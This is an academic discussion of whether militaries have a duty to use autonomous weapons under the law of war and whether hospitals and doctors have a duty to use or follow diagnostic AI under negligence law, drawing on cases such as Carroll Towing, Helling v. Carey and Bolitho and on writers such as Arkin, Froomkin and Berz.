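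As Riesen acknowledges, this argument applies equally to remotely controlled machines. A distant operator can also risk a robot to disarm someone. The argument is therefore a reason to send machines in place of soldiers, but it favours autonomous machines over remotely controlled ones only when combined with the point about guilt and psychological harm.

Riesen also answers a 2015 objection from Strawser and colleagues that autonomous weapons will always lack the moral judgement that decisions to kill require. He thinks the weapon doesn't need moral judgement, because people decide beforehand what counts as surrender, how much harm to bystanders is acceptable, and so on, and the machine applies those decisions. Only testing can show whether the machine can do this reliably, so his conclusion depends on evidence that the thought experiments don't provide.

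He writes that states are "obligated to deploy" autonomous weapons that follow the laws of war as well as human-controlled systems do on average. But he sets aside arms races and cost, does not try to answer every objection, and says he is not offering an all-things-considered verdict. The obligation is best read as a strong reason for deployment, which any case for a ban has to outweigh. For now, he recommends further research and development.

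### Arkin's case from civilian lives

Arkin comes closest to the general argument. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, from around 2013, he writes that if robots could obey the law of war as well as soldiers do or better, and so save innocent lives, this "could result in a moral requirement" to use them. Arkin (2015) again describes a moral imperative to use technology against the atrocities and mistakes that soldiers commit. Both passages suggest more than Simpson and Müller present him as claiming, which is only that fewer deaths would make autonomous weapons justified.

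He starts from the premise that soldiers have a dismal record. He lists reasons why war crimes persist despite training and legislation, such as revenge for heavy losses, unclear orders, immaturity and pressure to report a high body count. He blames the soldiers less than the conditions they fight under, which he says no human being can cope with. Still, he thinks that "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain".

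Arkin thinks a robot might do better than a soldier because it doesn't need to protect itself. A frightened soldier who sees a figure in a doorway may shoot before he knows who it is, but a robot can wait or move closer, even if it risks being destroyed. It can also operate without fear or anger. Its sensors may eventually include radar that sees through walls, and it can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. Arkin suggests it might also avoid scenario fulfilment, the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which is thought to have contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots that work alongside soldiers could also record and report abuses, and soldiers who know this may behave better.

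Most of these points compare a robot with a soldier on the spot, and the case for autonomy is weaker when the comparison is with a remotely piloted drone. A drone's pilot has no need to shoot in self-defence either, and the drone can carry the same sensors. As Olsthoorn notes, its pilot may also be less prone to frustration, peer pressure and the wish for revenge than troops on the ground. The autonomous weapon's remaining advantages are mainly that it has no emotions at all, does not jump to conclusions as people do, and processes information quickly. The value of speed depends on how much time there is. In the Atlantic Council essay, the defence analyst T. X. Hammes thinks that democracies must field autonomous weapons, but he accepts that the United States was right not to use them when it spent days or weeks preparing to kill one person and senior officers could consult lawyers. His case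 concerns wars in which thousands of drones are in the air and the enemy jams the radio links to their pilots.

Arkin's argument therefore needs evidence that autonomous weapons spare more civilians than the best human-directed alternative, and he does not claim to have it. His laboratory's prototype was tested only in simulation, and he calls this work "baby-steps". He claims that no fundamental scientific barrier prevents a robot from obeying the law of war better than soldiers do, though he expects this to happen "not soon and not easily".

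He also attaches conditions to the use of such weapons:

- they should carry out only narrow missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone;
- they should fight in intense wars between states, where they are less likely to meet civilians than in a counterinsurgency;
- they should work alongside soldiers, without replacing them;
- a person should be able to override them while they are operating.

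Arkin's last condition, an override, is hard to reconcile with Hammes's case, which assumes that the enemy can cut the link an override would need. The condition may be impossible to meet where autonomy is most useful to an army.

Arkin supports a moratorium until the weapons meet the standard, and he says he would not oppose a ban if they could not reduce civilian casualties. In 2015 he wrote that the moratorium should cover both development and deployment. This is slightly puzzling, since he also wants a large research programme to find out whether the weapons can be made good enough. Presumably he would allow laboratory research but stop armies from turning it into weapons. His argument currently supports a duty to find out, like the one Meehl urged on psychologists. The duty to use the weapons would apply only once they met the standard, which he says nobody has yet achieved.

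A weapon could also pass his test and still leave civilians worse off. Arkin mentions the worry that robots would make it easier for states to go to war, and says he has answered it elsewhere. Riesen replies that the worry applies to every technology that makes fighting safer for one's own side, and that only evidence can show how large the effect is. That reply is fair, but it leaves the size of the effect open. If a new weapon halves civilian deaths per strike but the state carries out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths rise by half.

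Arkin supports his moral imperative by comparing autonomous weapons with guided bombs. He reports that Human Rights Watch has described the use of precision-guided munitions in cities as a moral imperative, and he thinks this contradicts its call for a ban on autonomous weapons, since these are in effect guided munitions that can move around. But the two positions can be consistent. A guided bomb is more precise because it lands closer to the point a person has chosen. An autonomous weapon also has to choose the target, and it can hit exactly what it aims at and still aim at the wrong person. One can hold that people must use the most precise means of hitting their targets and that people must select those targets. Whether the second belief is justified depends on arguments that go beyond precision, including Robert Sparrow's.

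### What the law of war requires

The law of war contains a rule much like the first premise of the general argument, that people must choose the less harmful way of acting when this requires little sacrifice. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges those who plan an attack to "take all feasible precautions" in choosing weapons and tactics, so as to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians and their property. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but *On a Differential Law of War* (Blum, 2011) notes that lawyers now regard most of it as customary law, which binds all states.

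This duty of precautions in attack is separate from the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians relative to the expected military advantage. Suppose a commander expects an unguided bomb on an enemy command post to kill six civilians and a guided bomb to kill two, and the post is so important that even six deaths would not be excessive. Proportionality then permits either bomb, but the duty of precautions requires the guided one if the commander can feasibly use it. Gross (2016), in *The New Way of War*, follows Walzer in holding that this obligation comes first, whatever the proportionality calculation shows.

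After the Gulf War of 1991 and the Kosovo campaign, lawyers debated whether an army that has guided bombs must always use them. Gross reports that most of them concluded that no rule required this. A new rule of customary law needs consistent practice by many states and a belief among those states that the law requires it. One writer Gross cites saw a customary rule emerging for attacks in cities, but others found no basis in the treaties for requiring an army to use only guided weapons.

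Guided weapons also do not always harm fewer civilians. In open country with no civilians nearby, accuracy makes no difference to them. In a city, dust from earlier explosions or a building with a lot of glass can scatter the laser beam that guides a Hellfire missile, and a helicopter's unguided cannon may then be more accurate. *Precision Air Warfare* notes that smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 could prevent pilots from identifying targets by sight. A bomb that lands exactly where the pilot wanted will still kill the wrong people if the intelligence was wrong. A general duty to use whatever weapon engineers classify as precise would therefore sometimes lead to more civilian deaths. Article 57 is a better rule because it concerns the harm a commander can expect from a particular attack.

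Gross finds that drones are in a similar legal position. No treaty deals specifically with their use in war, and too few states have used them consistently to create a customary duty. But Gross argues that the existing rules can be interpreted to imply one. If drones help an army hit military targets more accurately and kill fewer civilians, and if commanders must do everything feasible to spare civilians, then a commander who can use a drone should choose it over a less discriminating weapon. The first premise is the weak point, because it depends on casualty figures that researchers dispute.

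Gross prefers to let the details of the duty develop case by case. Most of the law on weapons tells states what they must not use, and it is harder to define a duty to use something. If the enemy jams the drones, it is unclear whether the commander must call off the attack or may send manned aircraft. Using a drone that an army owns may also not be feasible on a given day because there are not enough crews. By some accounts, the American military needs about 30 people to operate a Predator or Reaper and another 80 to analyse the data it collects. Because so much is uncertain, Gross doubts that prosecutors will be able to charge anyone with a crime for failing to use a drone, at least at first.

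The drones in Gross's article have human pilots, but the same reasoning seems to apply to autonomous weapons. If a commander expects an operator-directed missile to kill two civilians and an autonomous weapon to kill one, Article 57, as Gross describes it, gives the commander a reason to launch the autonomous weapon. The duty concerns expected harm to civilians, with no exception for cases where a person would otherwise choose the target. It is narrower than Riesen's argument because it gives no weight to soldiers' guilt or to the lives of enemy fighters whom a robot could disarm.

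It also applies only to lawful weapons. Additional Protocol I requires states to review whether every new weapon is lawful, and Arkin accepts that nobody may use an autonomous weapon until it has been shown to distinguish civilians from fighters and keep incidental harm proportionate. The commander would also need good grounds for the estimate of one death. A manufacturer's brochure is not enough, and without a record of the weapon's performance in similar places, the commander may have no basis for preferring it.

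American policy has so far allowed commanders to use autonomous weapons but has not required them to. A January 2023 Pentagon directive requires designs that leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgement" about using force, and it sets up an approval process for new weapons. Hammes complains in the Atlantic Council essay that the directive doesn't mention a moral imperative to deploy autonomous weapons.

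### Whether better-equipped states owe more

The duty covers only feasible precautions, so an army that owns no guided bombs does not break the law by failing to use them. An army that has them might break it by attacking the same target with unguided bombs. In practice, the same rule already requires more of rich states than of poor ones.

Blum asks whether the law should go further and openly hold powerful states to stricter standards. Treaties on trade and the environment do this under the name of common but differentiated responsibilities. A rich country may have to cut its emissions more than a poor one, for example, because it can afford to. By the same reasoning, the United States might have to develop and use more precise and expensive weapons than its enemies. The law of war has traditionally applied equally to all sides, whatever their cause or strength, with small exceptions. A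 state must house prisoners of war as well as it houses its own troops in the same area, so prisoners of a rich army can expect better quarters.

Blum thinks states are unlikely to agree on different rules for strong and weak armies, and that courts and monitors are more likely to introduce them by interpreting flexible words such as "excessive". She doesn't say whether they should. Stricter duties for the strong might save civilians, but a weaker enemy could exploit those duties, for instance by hiding its fighters among civilians. The duties could also change how willing each side is to go to war. Blum concludes that the overall humanitarian effect is impossible to predict in general. Heller's reply, *On a Differential Law of War: A Response* (2011), nevertheless concludes that her analysis supports requiring strong states to spend more than weak ones on buying and using precision weapons.

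Heller's proposal would close a gap in Article 57. Commanders can only choose among the weapons their state already has, so if the duty covered only those weapons, a ministry could avoid it by never buying the better one. Gross asks whether a duty to use drones must therefore include a duty to develop or buy them. But he also wonders whether a state's reasons for going without should count. A country might object to drones on principle, expect no wars, or prefer to spend the money on something else. It would be odd to require a country with a small army and no enemies to buy drones so that it can fight humanely.

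Cost may matter less than it did when Blum and Gross wrote. *Review of Strawser's "Moral Predators"* points out that Ukraine has used commercial drones that cost at most a few hundred dollars each. But a weapon that reliably distinguishes civilians from soldiers is different from a cheap drone with a camera and a grenade, and it may remain expensive to develop and test even if each copy is cheap.

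Gross also raises the possibility that states with the technology should share it with states without it. If precise weapons make war less deadly for civilians, it seems better for more armies to have them. Blum had already asked, as an extreme case, whether the United States should have to give such weapons to Iran, North Korea or Al Qaeda. The case for sharing assumes that the recipient wants to spare civilians, since an army that wants to kill them can use a more precise weapon for that too.

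## The case for a duty to use diagnostic AI in medical negligence law

Article 57 applies only to armies, but negligence law imposes a similar duty on everyone. A person who fails to take reasonable care, and so injures someone to whom they owed that care, must pay compensation. Doctors must meet the standard of care, which means acting as a reasonably competent professional would. A court could therefore find that a hospital should have used a diagnostic program, even if no statute mentions one, if it decided that a reasonable hospital would have done so.

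### The Hand formula

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944 six barges broke loose in New York harbour after men from a tug had adjusted their ropes. One, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in it. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but the man in charge of it had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak and it sank with its cargo of flour.

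Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He ruled only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless that person had an excuse for being away.

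The breast-screening program from earlier misses 2 fewer cancers per 1,000 women than the radiologist but raises 50 more false alarms. To apply the formula, suppose, with invented prices, that the program costs £10 a scan and each false alarm costs £400 in further tests, lost time and worry. The extra false alarms add £20 a scan, so B is £30. P is the fall in the chance of a missed cancer, which is 2 in 1,000 rather than the radiologist's whole miss rate of 3 in 1,000, because the program still misses one of those cancers. If a missed cancer is a loss of £50,000, P × L is £100. That is more than £30, so a hospital that doesn't use the program is negligent by this test. The result would reverse if a missed cancer cost less than £15,000, or if the disease were ten times rarer and B stayed the same.

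English courts weigh much the same factors, along with the social usefulness of the defendant's activity, but Berz describes their approach as a framework for judgement rather than a formula. B also includes more than the price of the software, because hospitals have to train staff and fit the program into their existing systems. The NHS has identified 29 compliance steps for deploying AI, 20 of which are legally necessary.

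### Two cases against professional custom

Other people's conduct is not part of the formula. A defendant's natural reply is still that hardly anyone else took the precaution, but American lawyers usually cite two cases to show that this reply can fail.

The older case is *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a Second Circuit decision also written by Hand. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York passed a safe anchorage in fair weather. A gale caught them off New Jersey the next day, and two barges sank. A radio forecast had predicted strong winds, but neither tug had a working receiver. In a passage that Whitney reprints in the course page *Economics 319*, Hand noted that the crews had brought their own sets, partly as toys, and that only one towing company supplied them. He still found the tugs at fault, writing that common practice is not always prudent because a whole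 trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

That sentence went further than the case required. Hand added that there was no custom at all concerning receivers, since some tugs had them and some did not. According to Casebriefsco's case summary, *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge had even found that almost all coastal tugs used radio. On either account, the owner was not following a settled practice of going without receivers.

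In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court overruled a settled medical practice. Barbara Helling had been seeing two eye specialists since 1959, for short sight and later for irritation from her contact lenses. They first measured the pressure in her eyes in October 1968, when she was 32, and found glaucoma. She had already lost essentially all her peripheral vision. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve and usually has few symptoms until the damage is irreversible. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40, because so few of them have the disease. A jury found for the doctors. The Supreme Court reversed the verdict and held the doctors negligent as a matter of law, leaving only the amount of damages to decide.

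One of the doctors put the incidence of glaucoma at about 1 in 25,000 or less under 40, and at 2 to 3 per cent over 40. If a test cost $5 (an invented price) and always caught the disease in time, the Hand formula would require testing a patient under 40 only if the loss of sight counted as more than $125,000. For a patient over 40, a loss of $250 would be enough. If a patient needed four tests between the ages of 20 and 40, the first figure would rise to $500,000. Blindness at 32 may well be as bad as that, but it was not absurd for the profession to draw the line for testing at 40.

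The judges said, without doing this calculation, that the one patient in 25,000 was "entitled to the same protection" as patients over 40. Taken literally, this would make rarity irrelevant, and doctors would have to run every cheap test on everyone. The decision is easier to defend on the other facts the court stressed: the test was simple, harmless and inexpensive, involved no judgement, and left no doubt about the result.

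*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) reports that critics attacked *Helling* and that no other court followed it directly. But in *Harris v. Groth* (1983), the Washington Supreme Court held that state legislation measures doctors by reasonable prudence rather than by the practice of their profession. Other states have moved the same way without relying on *Helling*, and by 2009 almost half had replaced a standard based on what most doctors do with one of reasonable care.

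The devices in both cases only supplied information. A captain who hears the forecast still chooses whether to take shelter, and a doctor who finds high pressure in an eye orders more tests. The rulings therefore support a duty to adopt a good source of information, but not a duty to follow it. Unlike the pressure test as the court described it, a program that reads scans also misses some cancers and raises false alarms, so somebody has to judge whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

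### Bolam and Bolitho

English law gives professional opinion more weight. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy because the doctors had neither given him a relaxant drug nor restrained him. Medical practice on both points varied at the time. The hospital was not negligent, because the law protects doctors who follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if that body is a minority.

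*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added that the expert opinion supporting a doctor's practice must have a logical and defensible basis, so radiologists who read scans unaided cannot rely solely on the fact that a respectable group of colleagues does the same. Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that where a practice involves risks, a reasonable view presupposes that the experts have weighed them against the benefits. The case concerned a child who died after doctors had not intubated him, and the defendant won because the experts who supported not intubating had defensible reasons. Berz reports that courts have since used *Bolitho* to question doctors who did not use available diagnostic technology, in cases where even a small chance of serious harm made it illogical not to refer the patient.

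Under these tests, a patient whose cancer a radiologist missed while working without AI would have to show that no responsible body of radiologists still worked that way, or that those who did could not defend the practice. They could probably defend it if they had examined the program's record and worried about false alarms or its performance on patients like theirs, but a court might well reject the practice under *Bolitho* if they had never examined that record.

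National guidelines may change the legal position faster than any lawsuit. English judges increasingly treat guidance from bodies such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) as evidence of proper practice, and expect a doctor who departs from it to explain why. If NICE recommended a program for reading breast scans, a hospital without it would be expected to give a reason.

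The patient must also prove that the program would probably have made a difference, and this can defeat a claim even when the program is clearly better. Suppose it would catch 4 in 10 of the cancers that radiologists miss. If that average is the only evidence, no patient can show that the program would probably have caught hers. In practice, her lawyers could ask for someone to run the program on her stored scan. Froomkin and colleagues point out that the lawyers would need the program exactly as it was at the time. That is easier if the supplier releases the program in fixed versions and keeps the old ones. Berz argues that courts may draw inferences against a party that failed to preserve records it controlled.

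### How a legal duty could remove the doctor

Froomkin and colleagues (two law professors and a computer scientist) make the fullest argument that American malpractice law will come to require the use of diagnostic AI. They expect this duty to save lives at first but then to drive doctors out of diagnosis, after which the machines may stop improving. They want to change the law before that happens.

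Their argument generously assumes that the machine is superior, meaning that it makes significantly fewer errors of one kind and no more of the other, or fewer of both. The screening program in the example above would not qualify, because it raises more false alarms. They think a court might accept such a program anyway, but they leave that case aside.

Once a machine is superior in this sense, they say, the standard of care will soon include it. They compare it with the x-ray. In 1910 a Washington court held that failing to take an x-ray was not enough to decide a case for the patient. By 1928 an Oregon court had accepted that failing to x-ray an injured eye could be enough evidence of negligence to require an answer from the defendant, and by 1961 the requirement to take x-rays was well established. Automated defibrillators took only about a decade to go from the first clinical articles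 to the standard for emergency crews. A diagnostic program should meet fewer obstacles than either, since it puts nothing into the patient's body and can run on a distant computer. A high price need not prevent a duty, because the cost is spread over many patients. Early MRI scanners cost about $2 million plus $1 million to install, yet in many cases it is now malpractice not to use MRI.

Whether the premise holds yet depends on what the machine is replacing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of diagnostic AI trials, describes a Swedish trial that assigned about 106,000 women either to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening by radiologists with AI support. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary screening, and was just as good at clearing healthy women. This is close to what Froomkin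 and colleagues mean by superior, but the better results came from radiologists using a program. A court relying on this trial could require the program but would have no reason to dispense with the radiologist.

Froomkin and colleagues accept that doctor and machine together should be the standard for as long as they do better than the machine alone, but they expect the machine to catch up. The Hand formula would then no longer require a doctor's involvement. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a radiologist's check of each output costs £25 a scan and catches one more cancer in every 10,000 scans. With the loss still at £50,000, P × L is £5, which is less than the cost of the check, so leaving out the check is not negligent.

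Hospitals would have a financial reason to cut back on doctors' review of the program's diagnoses. At first they would pay for the program and as many doctors as before. To save money, they would then employ fewer doctors and give each one more diagnoses to review, until the doctors could catch little more than absurd mistakes. The doctors would still be liable for the mistakes they missed. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, meaning someone who absorbs the blame when a system fails.

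This second step is plausible, but it is happening more slowly than some people predicted. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whom Froomkin and colleagues quote, said about a decade ago that it was obvious that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years and that medical schools should stop training them. In the Swedish trial, the program cut the work of reading scans by 44 per cent, which could reduce demand for radiologists, but it did not replace them. Early evidence about medical students' interest in the field was mixed. A Canadian survey found that fear of AI discouraged many from radiology, while American training programmes in diagnostic radiology had their highest share of applicants since 2010.

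The third step concerns the data. Most diagnostic programs learn from images that doctors have labelled, for instance as tumour or no tumour. When a sharper scanner arrives, a radiologist can usually read its images straight away, but a program may need a large new set of labelled ones. If few radiologists are left, it is unclear who will label them. The old program could do it if patients had both the old scan and the new one. Taking two images is only a nuisance with photographs of skin, but with CT it would expose many people to extra radiation. The problem gets worse if machines also choose treatments. Suppose a program regularly mistakes one disease for another and every hospital treats patients accordingly. Nobody then tries the right treatment, so the records contain no evidence that it would have worked.

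There is a way round some of this. A program can learn from what later happens to patients instead of from a doctor's opinion of the image. Froomkin and colleagues object that collecting such data takes a lot of work and that some outcomes take years to appear. Both objections are fair, but the Swedish researchers did count the cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, so somebody can collect the data when there is a reason to. Outcomes are less help when the machine also chooses the treatment, because there is nothing to compare its choices with. The worry about data is therefore much stronger for treatment than for screening. (The related worry, that doctors who rely on AI lose their skill, has some early evidence behind it from colonoscopy.)

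### Requiring a doctor as well

Froomkin and colleagues consider several remedies. Exempting hospitals from liability for not using AI would leave the financial pressure in place and deprive patients of better diagnoses. A narrower rule would require doctors to consult the machine but protect them when they overrule it, unless they were grossly negligent. Froomkin and colleagues fear this would encourage too many overrides. They settle on a standard of care that always requires both use of the machine and meaningful review by a doctor, and leave courts to decide what counts as "meaningful". They call this the "least-worst solution", and admit that it will be expensive and that some patients may be unable to afford care they would otherwise have had.

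The harm would fall on present patients, while the benefit, if it came, would go mainly to future ones and might be small. A doctor's override can help improve the machine only when the doctor is right and the machine is wrong, and these cases become rarer as the machine improves. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the person was right and the machine wrong on 40. If the machine made only 10 errors, the doctor could supply at most 10 such corrections, and would have to spot the errors first.

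The remedy also goes further than the problem requires. Doctors have to keep reading scans to maintain a supply of human readings, but those readings don't have to determine the patient's care. Radiologists could read a random sample without seeing the program's output, and researchers could later compare both sets of readings with the patients' outcomes. Froomkin and colleagues consider a similar arrangement, in which a tax on diagnostic AI would pay for a standing corps of expert radiologists to monitor the machines and label new data. They find the idea attractive but worry that nobody would know how large the corps should be. Choosing its size seems easier than paying for a doctor to review every scan in the country.

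None of this counts against requiring a doctor when having one makes diagnosis more accurate. But the ordinary standard of care already supports that requirement, so no argument about data is needed.

### Where the law stands

American law does not yet work as Froomkin and colleagues predict. A chapter on liability in the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024), edited by Solaiman and Cohen, reports that no court had yet directly addressed liability for AI in healthcare. In March 2026 Berz still described the implications for medical negligence as underdeveloped. Both works reason from general principles and older cases.

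According to the handbook chapter, those principles currently push doctors towards using AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. In its example, a doctor chooses between two migraine drugs. The old drug is the standard treatment. The new one may work much better but can have severe side effects, and it is approved only for cancer patients. A program recommends one of them, the doctor prescribes one, and the patient comes to harm because the other would have been the right choice.

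| Program recommends | Doctor prescribes | Liability now | If following the program becomes standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old drug | Old drug | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Old drug | New drug | Likely | Likely |
| New drug | Old drug | Unlikely | Possible |
| New drug | New drug | Likely | Unlikely |

At present liability depends only on the drug, so the program's advice makes no difference. A duty to follow that advice would appear in the third row, but the chapter predicts that it will be slow to emerge. Many American courts, much like *Bolam*, protect doctors who follow a respectable minority of the profession, and the chapter interprets this protection as covering outdated practices. The chapter also suggests that doctors are unlikely to lose their skills soon, because the law lets them practise as before.

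Froomkin and colleagues read the same doctrine more narrowly, and think it protects a minority only while the evidence is in dispute, not doctors who refuse to modernise. No AI case has tested either reading. The chapter's example may also overstate how much the law discourages the use of AI in diagnosis. Prescribing an unapproved drug departs from normal care, but recalling a woman because a program has marked her scan does not, so a radiologist can usually follow that advice at little legal risk.

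Any duty to follow a diagnostic AI's recommendations would have limits. The handbook chapter gives the example of a program that recommends a very high dose of thalidomide for a pregnant patient's mild nausea. Froomkin and colleagues agree that a doctor who acted on a plainly ludicrous output would be negligent, even after the machine had become the standard of care.

Hospitals are in a different position from individual radiologists because they usually buy the software. They can be liable for negligence by their employees and sometimes by independent doctors they present as their own. They also have direct duties to choose and supervise their staff carefully, which courts might extend to AI. These rules make it easier to hold a hospital liable for buying a bad program than for buying none.

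Regulators have already let some systems act alone. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a program that detects diabetic eye disease and gives a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. Sánchez reports that in a trial of 900 people with diabetes, it detected 87.2 per cent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of people without the eye disease. The authorisation makes it lawful to use the program without a specialist, but obliges no one to do so. A system that went further and offered treatment directly to patients could break many American states' laws against practising medicine without a licence.

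The European Union's AI Act treats many medical programs as high-risk and requires developers to design them so that people can oversee their use. This requirement does not reserve each decision for a doctor. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The EU has also withdrawn a proposed directive on liability for AI.

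Legislatures can create a duty without waiting for a lawsuit. After Robert Guthrie developed a cheap test for phenylketonuria, a disorder that doctors can treat best if they find it in infancy, American states passed laws requiring hospitals to screen newborns. A state could likewise require hospitals to use a diagnostic program.

### Legal duties and moral duties

A hospital can break a moral duty to use the better program without breaking the law. Negligence law provides a remedy only when a patient has been harmed, sues and can prove the cause. If the general argument is right, a hospital that knowingly keeps the less accurate method does wrong as soon as it makes that choice, even to patients who never find out. *Bolam* widens the gap between the legal and moral duties. A radiologist who works unaided may be excused for trusting the judgement of other responsible doctors who do the same,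 but patients are no safer as a result.

The law can also require what morality does not. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of the baby's heartbeat during labour would halve deaths in labour and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined this, but Froomkin and colleagues report that malpractice verdicts continued and American hospitals went on using the monitors in about 85 per cent of births. Doctors might have had a legal reason to use the monitors long after the medical reason had weakened. Courts could make the same mistake if they required diagnostic AI on the strength of early trials.

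Liability does not always imply blame. Justice Utter agreed with the result in *Helling* but was uneasy that a finding of negligence seemed to morally blame doctors who had done everything their profession prescribed. He would have made them pay without finding them at fault, because an innocent patient should not bear a loss that a simple test would have prevented. A court could likewise hold a hospital liable for lacking a diagnostic program without deciding whether anyone there had behaved badly.

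Law and morality may conflict most sharply over when doctors should override the machine. Froomkin and colleagues think that most doctors should, ethically, rely on a machine with a much better record, even when they believe their own diagnosis is better, provided the machine's answer is at least plausible. That goes too far when a radiologist knows that the patient once had surgery at the suspicious spot and the program has only the image. If such overrides are usually right, she ought to make them. But once the program is the standard of care, each override carries what they call "a terrible malpractice risk", because if the spot does turn out to be cancer, she will have to explain to a jury why she ignored the more accurate machine.

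## The view that a duty arises only after trusted institutions have validated the machine

Berz argues that, under English law, a radiologist who overrides a program that is more accurate on average has to justify herself only if a trusted body had endorsed the program and she could make sense of its output. Those who hold this view agree with Meehl and Dawes that a machine's accuracy can help to create a duty, but they think the duty begins only when someone other than the maker has checked the accuracy and the user knows enough to rely on the machine sensibly.

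### Berz's conditions

The legal test for negligence is whether a doctor acted reasonably given what she could know. Berz argues that she can learn less from a program's published results than it seems, because she usually can't examine the records the program was trained on or tell whether those patients were like hers. Berz cites research in which models widely used in hospitals missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. Many such models are trained on old health records and perform poorly on unusual patients, such as those with abnormal vital signs.

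A doctor who prescribes a drug may know little about the trials, but she knows that the drug met clear standards of safety and effectiveness. The CE or UKCA mark, which allows a company to sell a medical device in Europe or Britain, gives her much less assurance about an AI program because the standards for AI are less developed.

Berz therefore sets three conditions for a duty to adopt a program:

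- a regulator has approved it, so that using it is lawful;
- a body such as NICE or one of the Royal Colleges has endorsed it, after considering whether it works in practice and is worth its cost;
- doctors can find out before using it what it is for, where its data came from and where it performs badly.

Once a program meets these conditions, doctors should use it by default, and a doctor who doesn't must explain why. A doctor has a good reason if the program was unavailable, the patient was unlike those it was designed for, the patient refused it after hearing what it does, or there is evidence of bias in the training data. General unease or a few bad experiences are not good reasons.

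A doctor has a duty to follow the program in a particular case only if she can also understand, in clinical terms, why it gave its output. Berz gives the example of a program that reports "malignancy risk: 0.72", which alone gives a doctor little to work with. A better display would also show how uncertain the estimate is, whether the patient is unlike those in the training data, and which features raised the estimate, such as the lesion's size and growth rate. For a scan, the program could highlight the regions that most influenced its output. If it reports a tumour but highlights an irrelevant region, the doctor has a reason to doubt the report and may be negligent if she doesn't check it by other means.

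Even when all the conditions hold, the duty is modest and far weaker than the one Dawes demands. The doctor must take the recommendation seriously and give a clinical reason if she departs from it.

Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, reach a similar position but pay more attention to working conditions. They imagine two clinicians at different hospitals who have the same validated program. One has had training and can get help when an output looks odd. The other has little besides the program. It may be reasonable for the law to demand different things of them, even though the program is equally accurate at both hospitals. This suggests that a hospital does not fully meet its duty to adopt a program just by buying a licence.

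One of Berz's arguments is weaker than the rest. She says that the Hand formula can't be applied properly to opaque programs because nobody can estimate the risk in the individual case. But a hospital deciding whether to adopt a program needs the risk across all its patients, and a trial can measure that without anyone looking inside the program. The Swedish screening trial did this for radiologists working with AI. The argument works better against a duty to follow, because a doctor with one patient in front of her does need to know whether the average applies. (Berz also worries that a good average can hide harm to minority groups.)

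### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing the verdict

Philosophers have a parallel debate about belief. Linda Zagzebski and others accept the track-record argument and hold that a much more reliable authority's verdict should replace your own reasons, a view called preemptionism.

Lange considers whether the same holds for AI. He thinks some programs could count as authorities even if they have no beliefs, because what matters is that they are in a better position to get the answer right. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) attributes a similar view to the philosopher Rico Hauswald. But Lange rejects preemptionism. He argues that three objections philosophers have raised against deferring to human experts in this way are more serious when the authority is a machine.

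One risk of deferring to an expert is that the expert may have overlooked something you know. If a program is nearly always right, you may assume that it has already taken your information into account. Another risk is that people can get stuck trusting a bad authority. A human expert may hesitate or contradict himself, which gives others a chance to notice, but a program often gives no such sign. Finally, someone who adopts an expert's verdict gives up her own grounds for belief. A human expert can usually give her other grounds, while many programs give only the verdict.

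The last objection is the least troubling for patients. A doctor who defers without understanding loses something, but most patients would accept that in exchange for a correct diagnosis. The other two objections matter more because they concern mistakes that nobody catches.

Lange recommends weighing the machine's verdict with the rest of the evidence, and the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no questions shows the benefit. The machine answered 940 correctly, so a doctor who replaces her judgement with its verdict should be 94 per cent confident every time. If she also considers her own opinion, she has some indication of which cases are risky.

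| Cases | Number | Machine right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and machine agree | 880 | 860 | 98% |
| Doctor and machine disagree | 120 | 80 | 67% |
| All | 1,000 | 940 | 94% |

If the doctor and the machine disagree and she must choose one of the two answers, she should choose the machine's, as the track-record argument says. But doctors often have other options, such as ordering another test. A 33 per cent chance of error is a much better reason for another test than a 6 per cent chance, and a doctor who has set her own opinion aside will not notice the difference.

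Lange's rule of deferring by default, with four exceptions, is closer to preemptionism than this suggests. A doctor who has looked at the same scan and simply disagrees falls under none of the exceptions, so under the rule she should accept the program's answer, though she can be less sure of it.

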